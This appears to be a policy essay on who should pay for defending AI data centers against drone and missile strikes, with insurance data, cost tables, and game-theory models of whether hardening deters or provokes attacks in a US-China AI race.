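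On August 24, 2026, Putin issued Decree No. 604, which lets the state take temporary control of a business that fails to protect critical infrastructure or is slow to repair it. Ineffective measures against drones are one of the grounds, according to Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026). Critical infrastructure includes communications and anything else that the state considers important to security, the economy or daily life, so the definition could cover a data center. The administrator can run the business but not sell it, and pays for the administration out of the business's income. The law firm thinks the decree can be read as requiring companies to arrange and pay for their own drone defense.

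The decree doesn't specify who should pay, what measures are enough or how quickly an owner must make repairs. It also doesn't divide responsibility between refinery owners and the defense ministry, which worries the owners, according to Meduza's *Here’s what we know about Putin’s decree empowering the Russian state* (2026). A company that wants to jam drones has to hire licensed guards and get approval from several agencies. The military is also short of air defense systems, according to TWZ's *Ukraine situation report*. The state can therefore punish owners for lacking defenses that it forbids, delays or can't provide itself.

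Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov defended the decree, saying that owners often neglect security. Some probably do, and the fear of losing a business is a powerful reason to buy nets, but it could also discourage owners from investing in a site at all. Legal experts quoted in Euronews' *Putin signs decree allowing state seizure of businesses hit by drone strikes* (2026) called the decree "hybrid nationalisation" and warned that officials could use security failures as a pretext to seize assets. Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov denied that it meant nationalization and promised that the state would use it selectively. Owners have reason to worry, because Danone's Russian business and the brewer Baltika both changed hands earlier after the state put them under temporary management.

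Ukraine relies more on public bodies to protect its energy sites. State bodies built the transformer shelters, and the military commands the air defense. Investigators criticized shelter prices, which shows that public money doesn't guarantee good value. Foreign donors provided a useful check by refusing to fund the most expensive design at every site. A government that pays for data center defenses would need a similar check.

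### Insurance, contracts and unpaid losses

Insurance could in principle settle part of the dispute, because owners who built in safe places or hardened their sites would pay lower premiums. But Tom Harper of the insurance broker Gallagher explains in Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* that ordinary policies almost always exclude war. Owners have to buy separate war cover, which became scarce in 2026 just when they needed it.

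*The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports prices from an executive at Aon, another large insurance broker. The annual cost of a policy paying up to $100 million for war and terrorism damage rose from $250,000 before the Iran war to $5 million by early April, or from 0.25% to 5% of the insured sum. The most cover a data center developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million. For a $30 billion campus, that is a drop from 10% to 0.3% of its value.

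The war exclusion also causes disputes. It is simple to apply to an Iranian drone strike during a war, but harder to apply to arson by someone a foreign state may have paid. McGuireWoods' *A New Risk Landscape for AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a company's early description of what caused a loss can affect whether the insurer pays. The law firm also advises cloud customers to check their contingent business interruption cover, which pays when a supplier's failure stops their own business.

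Russia's Supreme Court rejected the exclusion in 2025, ruling that an insurer had to pay for damage from shelling and drones because Russia had never officially declared war. Insurers responded by removing drone attacks from their standard policies and selling separate, more expensive coverage for them. Prokopenko puts publicly disclosed payouts to large businesses for drone damage at about 1 billion rubles in 2025, or about 1% of the direct damage that an insurance broker estimated for the oil and gas sector alone. Some payouts may not have been disclosed.

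When insurers don't pay, contracts decide who bears the loss. Cloud companies commonly use a force majeure clause, which excuses them from their obligations when something beyond their control happens. Kommersant reported that when Yandex added drone attacks to the clause in its user agreement, it said it was only making the wording uniform because many of its services already had this term. That makes the change a weaker sign of poor planning than Meduza took it to be. Yandex's online marketplace had also disclaimed liability for drone damage after strikes on Russian warehouses, according to Censor.NET's *After Ukrainian drone attacks, Yandex Market disclaims liability*.

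Yandex later told cloud customers that the force majeure period had lasted from October 8 to November 18 (Kommersant). Its fee waiver was due to end more than two weeks before that period did. The waiver also covered office software, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Waives Cloud and Software Fees After Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). Amazon refunded its customers' March charges for the affected region, which Forbes reported cost an estimated $150 million. Such refunds cover the price of the disrupted service but not a business's lost records or sales, so customers bore much of the loss.

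Governments have stepped in when private insurers wouldn't cover an attack. After September 11, 2001, the United States began sharing terrorism losses with insurers, and Britain has had a state-backed reinsurer, Pool Re, since 1993. Both schemes were set up for terrorism, so one for missile strikes would need its own rules. In 2026, a US government finance agency moved to provide political risk insurance for shipping in the Gulf, which is closer to what Harding proposes for technology companies. An insurance economist quoted in Maritime Professional compared covering the ships to "insuring a burning building". Unlike ships, data centers can't leave the area. A state that insured them cheaply would encourage companies to build more of them within range, so it should charge for the risk and require basic hardening.

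### What an extra 1% buys

Each $300 million spent on defense adds 1% to the price of a $30 billion campus. At Epoch AI's prices, $30 billion buys a campus of about 790 megawatts and includes about $9.5 billion for construction, so the same $300 million would add 3% to the construction cost. Dunton (2025), in a report for the American security industry's trade association, puts physical security at 5% or less of the build budget, and sometimes below 1% at major companies. A company that budgets 1% would quadruple its security spending by adding $300 million.

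The purchase price also leaves out crews, maintenance and reloads. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 84 staff, or $12.6 million a year at $150,000 each. Maintenance at 5% of the purchase price adds $15 million. Spending another $2 million a year on reloads would buy either nearly 700 interceptor drones at $3,000 each or four short-range missiles at $500,000 each. These running costs total about $30 million a year. Repaying the $300 million purchase price over ten years at 8% interest would add $45 million a year, bringing the total to $75 million, or about 1.1% of what the campus costs to own and run.

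Suppose a successful raid destroys $1 billion of hardware and closes the campus for about three and a half months, costing another $2 billion. The expected annual loss is $3 billion multiplied by the chance of such a raid in a given year. The table assumes that the first $300 million spent on defense would halve this loss.

| Chance of a raid per year | Expected loss without defense | Loss prevented | Net result after paying $75 million |
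|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | $6 million | $3 million | −$72 million |
| 1% (1 in 100) | $30 million | $15 million | −$60 million |
| 5% (1 in 20) | $150 million | $75 million | Break-even |
| 10% (1 in 10) | $300 million | $150 million | +$75 million |
| 25% (1 in 4) | $750 million | $375 million | +$300 million |

The first row roughly matches the risk estimated earlier for a large American campus, where this package would be a poor investment. A second $300 million would be harder to justify anywhere. If it prevented half of the remaining loss, it would pay for itself only if the chance of a raid reached 10% per year.

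War insurance prices offer a rough check on these probabilities. A raid on a $30 billion campus would almost certainly use up a $100 million policy, so an insurer charging $5 million a year for that policy would lose money if such raids happened more than once every 20 years. By the same reasoning, the prewar price implied an annual chance of at most 1 in 400. These limits are crude because the prices were for property in general, and Iran is more likely to attack a data center it has threatened by name than an ordinary hotel. Still, the probability implied by the Gulf price was close to the level at which the first $300 million of defense pays for itself, so a campus facing above-average danger there should buy that defense.

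The same figures can be used to calculate how much the government should contribute when losses spread beyond the owner. Suppose a raid would also cost other people $3 billion. At a 4% chance per year, the defense would save the owner $60 million and everyone else another $60 million. The owner wouldn't spend $75 million to save $60 million, even though the country as a whole would gain. A subsidy of just over $15 million would make the defense worthwhile for the owner. Spillovers therefore justify a government contribution, but seldom one that covers the whole cost.

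If the government paid for all of the defense, it could encourage companies to build in more dangerous places. Suppose a company can save $200 million a year on power and land by building where the chance of a raid is 10% instead of close to zero. If the company pays for its own defense, the risky site costs it an extra $225 million a year, of which $75 million is for the defense and $150 million is expected losses that the defense wouldn't prevent, so it builds at the safe site. If taxpayers cover the $75 million, the company's extra cost falls to $150 million, and it gains $50 million a year by choosing the risky site.

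### The companies that sell protection

Data center operators have begun to shop for protection themselves. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told Forbes that the industry was "rethinking" cloud security as conflicts between countries became more common. Executives at the drone defense company DroneShield and the radar maker Echodyne said the strikes on Amazon had led directly to inquiries from operators in the United States and the Middle East.

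Most of what these operators can buy costs far less than the $300 million package. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site, according to a security contractor. Counter-drone systems cost from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions. The lower-priced systems are likely to detect or jam small drones, but not to stop a group of long-range ones.

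Some companies also want to sell interception. Impact Drones, a San Francisco startup backed by the investor Y Combinator, plans to keep interceptor drones in sealed containers at the customer's site, where sensors would detect an attacker and launch an interceptor automatically. ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026) describes one model for slow, low-flying drones and a jet-powered one for faster targets. Both would navigate by camera, so jamming satellite signals wouldn't stop them. The company hoped to begin trial deliveries in the third quarter of 2026.

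An automatic launch would save the seconds a crew needs to get permission, but it would also remove the person who might notice that the target is a police helicopter. American data center owners couldn't legally use the system alone, so the most likely customers are governments, or owners in countries that let them defend themselves under military control. Matt McCrann, a former DroneShield executive, told Forbes that rules in the Middle East are more supportive of private jamming and interception.

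Forbes estimated that data center security could bring in up to $150 billion. The estimate multiplies the 250 gigawatts of computing that OpenAI has said it wants over eight years by $12 million per megawatt for land, power and buildings, then assumes that 5% of the total goes to security firms. The figure is better treated as a ceiling because it assumes that OpenAI builds everything it wants and spends at the top of the usual range. Sellers also have an interest in making the threat sound urgent. Before buying, an owner should ask for independent test results against fast drones and settle who is liable for falling debris.

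### Four ways to divide the work

**Owners provide and pay for everything.** This gives companies the best reason to build in safe places, and it works for fences, guards, nets and fire walls. It fails against missiles, because no company can buy a Patriot battery. It also leaves many separate crews deciding when to shoot, which is dangerous near airports. Russia's experience suggests it is risky to make owners responsible for threats they have neither the weapons nor the legal power to stop.

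**The government provides and pays for everything.** A single command could move weapons to wherever the danger was greatest, and small companies would get the same protection as large ones. But owners would have less reason to avoid risky sites or install cheap fire walls, and taxpayers would subsidize some of the world's richest companies. The protection might also never arrive, since a government short of interceptors will defend its cities and airbases first. Full public payment makes sense for data centers that do mainly military work, because the state would end up paying for their defense through its contracts anyway.

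**Companies build on military land.** The US Air Force began offering land on several of its bases to AI data center developers in 2025. A base already has a fence, armed guards and a commander who has more authority than a company does to act against drones. The rent could include a charge for protection.

But a base is one of the first places an enemy would attack, and many bases lack strong air defenses. Putting a commercial data center there could expose it to weapons aimed at the base and lead an enemy to think the data center is military too. A shared site is therefore reasonable for military computing and for work so sensitive that spies and saboteurs are the main worry. A commercial campus in a country that might face missile attack would be safer some distance from a base.

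**The state operates the weapons, while the owner hardens the site and pays a levy.** This is the best of the four arrangements for most commercial data centers. It keeps weapons under public command and makes the owner responsible for the things it controls, such as fire walls, spare cooling equipment and backups. The levy should be higher in dangerous places, so that companies consider the cost of defense when they choose a site, and lower for owners who harden their buildings. Where many other people depend on the data center, the government should pay part of the cost.

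A levy might be the full $75 million a year in the Gulf, but it could be far smaller in the United States. Eight trained police officers, enough to keep two on duty at all times, would cost $1.2 million a year at $150,000 each. A $3 million counter-drone system repaid over ten years would bring the total to less than $2 million a year. At a 1-in-500 chance of a raid, this spending would be worthwhile if it prevented a little over a quarter of the expected loss. The officers could deal with small drones launched nearby and some saboteurs, which are the more likely threats in the United States.

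Owners who pay a levy will expect protection in return, but a commander may need the guns elsewhere. The agreement should let the military move the guns in an emergency, and should suspend the levy while they are gone. It should also state that the levy doesn't buy protection from ballistic missiles, because the interceptors are too scarce to promise to anyone.

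## Does protecting data centers make conflict between AI rivals less likely?

Protecting a data center can deter an attack, because a government that expects its strike to fail has less reason to order one. But a government that sees a rival fortifying its data centers may want to strike before the work is finished. These effects matter most for the United States and China.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

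Much of the debate is a response to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If only one country controlled such AI, it might be able to dominate all the others, and any country that lost control of it could endanger everyone.

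Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect governments to sabotage any foreign project that seems to be getting close. Each government knows its own project is exposed too, so none makes an all-out bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it afterward.

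The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage that disables a data center. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible steps from least to most severe: cyberattacks, untraceable sabotage, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) A government would probably start with the milder steps, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

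Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building AI data centers far from cities. Delaney explains that an attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They argue that if a country hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions.

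### Would the threat work?

A government that threatens to attack if a rival's AI reaches a certain point must be able to tell when that has happened. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the theory assumes. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, nothing comparable is likely to reveal the first superintelligence.

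Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one useful warning sign is AI doing AI research entirely by itself. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can deter, because nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though the US government never said exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. That example is weaker than it looks, because Chinese hackers kept access to American infrastructure for years and may have been saving it for a crisis.

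Even a government that knew when to strike might not gain much. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner could rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether governments could keep up sabotage over time, and notes that most past sabotage happened in wartime.

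The quick recoveries of Yandex and Russia's refineries partly support these doubts, though a large training run would be harder to move. But Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States, so even a temporary delay of six months from an attack could erase American developers' lead.

The threat may also give a country little reason to halt its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three analysts at the RAND research organization, argued in an early reply that halting a project leaves a country about as badly off as having it destroyed. A country facing that choice might as well keep going and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it could instead continue by a slower and less threatening route. This is a good answer if rivals can tell the two routes apart, which again depends on how much they can see.

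Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The first two imply a 42% chance of a damaging Chinese campaign, though this could consist entirely of cyberattacks and sabotage.

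Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think an outright preventive war is unlikely. They also find that a country trying to keep its monopoly on advanced AI is more likely to start such a war than one trying to stop a rival from getting it, so the attacker could be the country in the lead.

### Two arguments about protection

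Mazarr argues that protection makes a rivalry more stable. If the United States disperses, hardens and defends its AI data centers, China gains less from attacking them and both governments can be patient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks.) Karl Mueller writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that most of these measures give a country little extra power to attack.

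Hendrycks and Khoja argue the opposite, that protecting data centers could make conflict more likely, because the protected computers might produce superintelligence. If only fear of sabotage was keeping a country from racing to build it, protection removes that restraint. Its rivals then have to trust its promises or attack while they still can.

The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would justify a desperate attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a small lead could quickly become overwhelming once AI automates its own research. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a rival has much more to fear from a fortified data center.

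Protection may also change which attack a rival chooses. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity, because a government that can slow a project by hacking has less need for missiles. The same reasoning applies to guards and fences, which make quiet sabotage harder. But weak security also helps thieves, extremists and countries that have no interest in a stable balance. Owners are more likely to face those threats than a Chinese missile, so weak security would leave them worse off overall.

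### Silos and missile shields

American and Soviet strategists had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Hardened silos, the underground concrete tubes that protect missiles until launch, made a surprise attack less attractive because more of the victim's missiles would survive to retaliate. Missile defenses around cities were more worrying because a country that had them might destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a first strike and hope to intercept the rest. In 1972, the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to two missile defense sites, which they later reduced to one.

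Under Mazarr's view, a protected data center is like a missile silo because it can survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument implies that it is more like a shielded city, because protection reduces the vulnerability that is supposed to restrain each side.

Neither comparison fits well. A silo protects the means of retaliation, but the United States could lose every AI data center and still have its nuclear weapons. Its leaders would therefore have no reason to "use or lose" a data center in a crisis, as they might with an exposed missile. Unlike a missile in a silo, a data center can also produce new dangers.

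Defenses for data centers also have a lower standard to meet than defenses for cities, since they only have to make an attack not worthwhile. A shield over cities would have to be nearly perfect, because one nuclear warhead can destroy a city. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection edited at RAND, argues that even AI-designed defenses could not achieve this, because an attacker could overwhelm them with decoys or smuggle in a bomb.

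Fearon also doubts that advanced AI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared country's nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to attack data centers out of desperation. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, even if it is wrong. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate the military power that AI will give it.

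The risk of conflict therefore depends partly on how a government protects its data centers. Guns and concrete around a campus don't weaken China's nuclear forces, but a national missile shield such as Golden Dome might, even if Washington built it for other reasons. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that countries worried by Golden Dome might automate their nuclear retaliation, which would be far more dangerous than a fortified campus.

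### A small model

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China as a series of decisions. A much simpler model with a single decision is enough to show the main effects of hardening.

Suppose a rival gains 100 if its strike succeeds and expects to lose 40 from all forms of retaliation, whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, the strike is worth 100*p* − 40 on average, so the rival strikes when *p* is above 0.4. If hardening cuts the chance from 0.7 to 0.3, the strike's average value falls from +30 to −10 and the rival no longer has a reason to strike.

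| Situation | Gain from success | Chance of success | Cost of striking | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 0.7 | 40 | +30 |
| Hardened site | 100 | 0.3 | 40 | −10 |
| No hardening, but fast recovery | 50 | 0.7 | 40 | −5 |
| Hardened site, cheap covert attack | 100 | 0.3 | 5 | +25 |
| No protection, believable threat of retaliation | 100 | 0.7 | 75 | −5 |

In the third row, backups and spare sites halve what the rival gains, so even an exposed site isn't worth attacking. This is why doubts about a strike's lasting effect matter so much. The fourth row shows the limit of hardening, which would have to push the chance of success below 0.05 to deter a covert attack that costs 5. Mueller notes that protection deters only if attacking is costly, because an attacker with little to lose can try even when it will probably fail.

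The first row implies that the rival should strike an unprotected site today. China and the United States haven't attacked each other's data centers, partly because the real harm to the attacker is probably far greater than 40. Each may also be unsure whether the other's AI will become dangerous, and it makes sense to wait while unsure.

Suppose the rival thinks the project has a 70% chance of proving dangerous and will know within a year whether it is. The rival gains from a strike only if the project is dangerous. Striking now is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 − 40 = +9. Waiting and striking only if the project proves dangerous is worth 0.7 × 30 = +21, so the rival waits.

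Now suppose the owner announces that its data centers will be hardened in a year. A strike after that would be worth −10 to the rival, so it wouldn't order one, and waiting is worth nothing. Striking now is still worth +9. A rival that would otherwise have waited now has a reason to attack at once, although the finished protection would have removed its motive.

The danger depends on when governments harden data centers. In this example, the rival strikes early only if it thinks the chance of a dangerous project is above 57% (40 ÷ 70). If it puts the chance at 30%, an early strike is worth −19 to it. Governments should therefore harden data centers well before anyone thinks superintelligence is close.

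They should also start with measures that work quickly. If moving work to existing sites cut a strike's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.5 within weeks, an early strike would be worth −5 even at the 70% estimate, and builders could add concrete protection more slowly. Designing protection into new halls also helps, because they are protected from the day they open.

### When only one side can harden quickly

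Suppose country A can harden its data centers within a year and country B can't. As just described, B is tempted to attack before A finishes. A also becomes more tempted to attack, because it has less to fear from B's response.

Suppose A expects to lose 40 by attacking B, including 21 from retaliation against its data centers (a 0.7 chance of losing 30). Hardening the data centers cuts that chance to 0.3 and the expected loss from retaliation to 9. A's total expected loss falls to 28, so it would now attack at any chance of success above 0.28 instead of 0.4. A strike on B's unprotected sites becomes worth +42 to A instead of +30. B therefore has reason to act before A's sites are hardened, because afterward its own strike would be less likely to succeed and A would have more to gain from attacking.

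If both sides harden their data centers, a strike is worth 0.3 × 100 − 28 = +2 to each. That is far below +30, but still slightly positive because each side also has less to fear from retaliation against them. Joint hardening works best when an attacker also expects to lose other things, such as trade or military bases.

Either China or the United States could harden its data centers first. China's government can direct where companies build and has easier access to electrical transformers. American computing is spread across more companies, which already makes it hard to destroy, but Mueller expects those companies to resist protective measures that make them less efficient. If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, the worst case is that the country leading in AI also hardens first, because it would then have an advantage to preserve and less fear of retaliation. To avoid this,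 the leading country could discuss its building schedule with its rival and not object when the rival protects its own sites.

### What the strikes of 2026 say about retaliation

Both sides hit data centers in the 2026 Iran war, and retaliation didn't prevent further attacks. Israel and the United States struck two in Tehran in the early weeks, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Noon Post. On March 11, a strike disrupted pay for Iran's armed forces by hitting a data center that was linked to Bank Sepah and held their salary data, according to CSIS. The same day, an Iranian outlet listed 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE as targets. Three weeks later, Iran attacked Bahrain again and damaged Amazon's operations there.

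Ukraine also failed to deter Russia from attacking Ukrainian data centers before the strike on Yandex. Ukraine retaliated in kind, and after Yandex it hit a Sberbank data center that was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. None of these accounts shows that Russia stopped in response.

Despite these cases, the threat of retaliation may still deter some attacks. When a threat works, there is no damage to count, and some governments may have quietly decided against an attack. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) observes that data centers can be "held hostage". Iran tried this when it threatened Stargate UAE, but a ceasefire followed within days, so it is unclear whether the threat influenced Washington.

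All these countries were also already at war, so in the model's terms the extra cost of a strike might have been 5 or 10 instead of 40. A Chinese strike on an American data center in peacetime would start a war between nuclear powers, so the extra cost would be far higher. But if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, their restraint could weaken quickly.

The threat of retaliation in kind is less likely to deter a rival with less to lose. Iran, for example, has far less computing at stake than the American companies it threatened. Mueller compares such an exchange of attacks to trading a rook for an opponent's queen in chess. A country losing the AI race might be willing to give up its own data centers to destroy the leader's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something else that it values.

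### Declared policies and agreements

Emily Harding's proposal that the United States treat an attack on key companies as an attack on itself would do this. Harding wants Washington to answer the first test of the policy with decisive force. If a rival sees a 50% chance that the United States would respond with punishment that inflicts a loss of 70, its expected loss from striking rises by 35 to 75. Even an unprotected site is then not worth attacking, as the last row of the table shows. A declaration also takes effect immediately, so it could protect a site during the year when builders are still working on it.

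The policy works only if rivals believe it. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. A precise red line makes the threat clearer, but an enemy then knows how far it can safely go. Harding would leave the list of companies vague, which avoids that problem but may encourage a rival to test whether a smaller company is covered.

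A declaration does much less to deter covert sabotage. If investigators had only a 20% chance of identifying the attacker, the expected punishment would fall from 35 to 7, and the cheap covert attack in the table would still be worth +18. Better investigation therefore strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone, and Mueller calls it plainly desirable. American data center owners could help by reporting intrusions.

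Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. In a partial precedent, India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. A similar list of data centers would be easy to compile, and commanders could not then claim that they didn't know what a listed building was.

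A promise not to attack data centers would be hardest to keep for the sites that matter most to a war effort. The Middle East Institute argues that data centers become part of that effort when armies use them for planning and targeting. An agreement that spared only civilian sites might therefore leave out the ones a rival most wanted to hit. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that it would also be hard to check which sites were civilian, because military and civilian AI can run on the same computers, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart might learn military or commercial secrets. They suggest requiring military AI to use distinct hardware or safety procedures.

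An agreement could also fail once fighting began. October's energy ceasefire in Ukraine reduced strikes for only about two weeks. An agreement made in peacetime would be more likely to last if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

Under the most promising bargain, a government would protect its data centers but let a rival verify how much computing they hold and whether they are running the kinds of AI research that both sides have agreed to limit. Spare equipment, concrete and drone defenses can protect a data center without hiding what it is doing. Mazarr also includes concealment among his protective measures, but a hidden project would frighten a rival that fears superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite early work on checking where chips are and on using AI to help inspect data centers. If those methods become reliable, a rival could find a hardened site less alarming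 than an exposed one that nobody can inspect.
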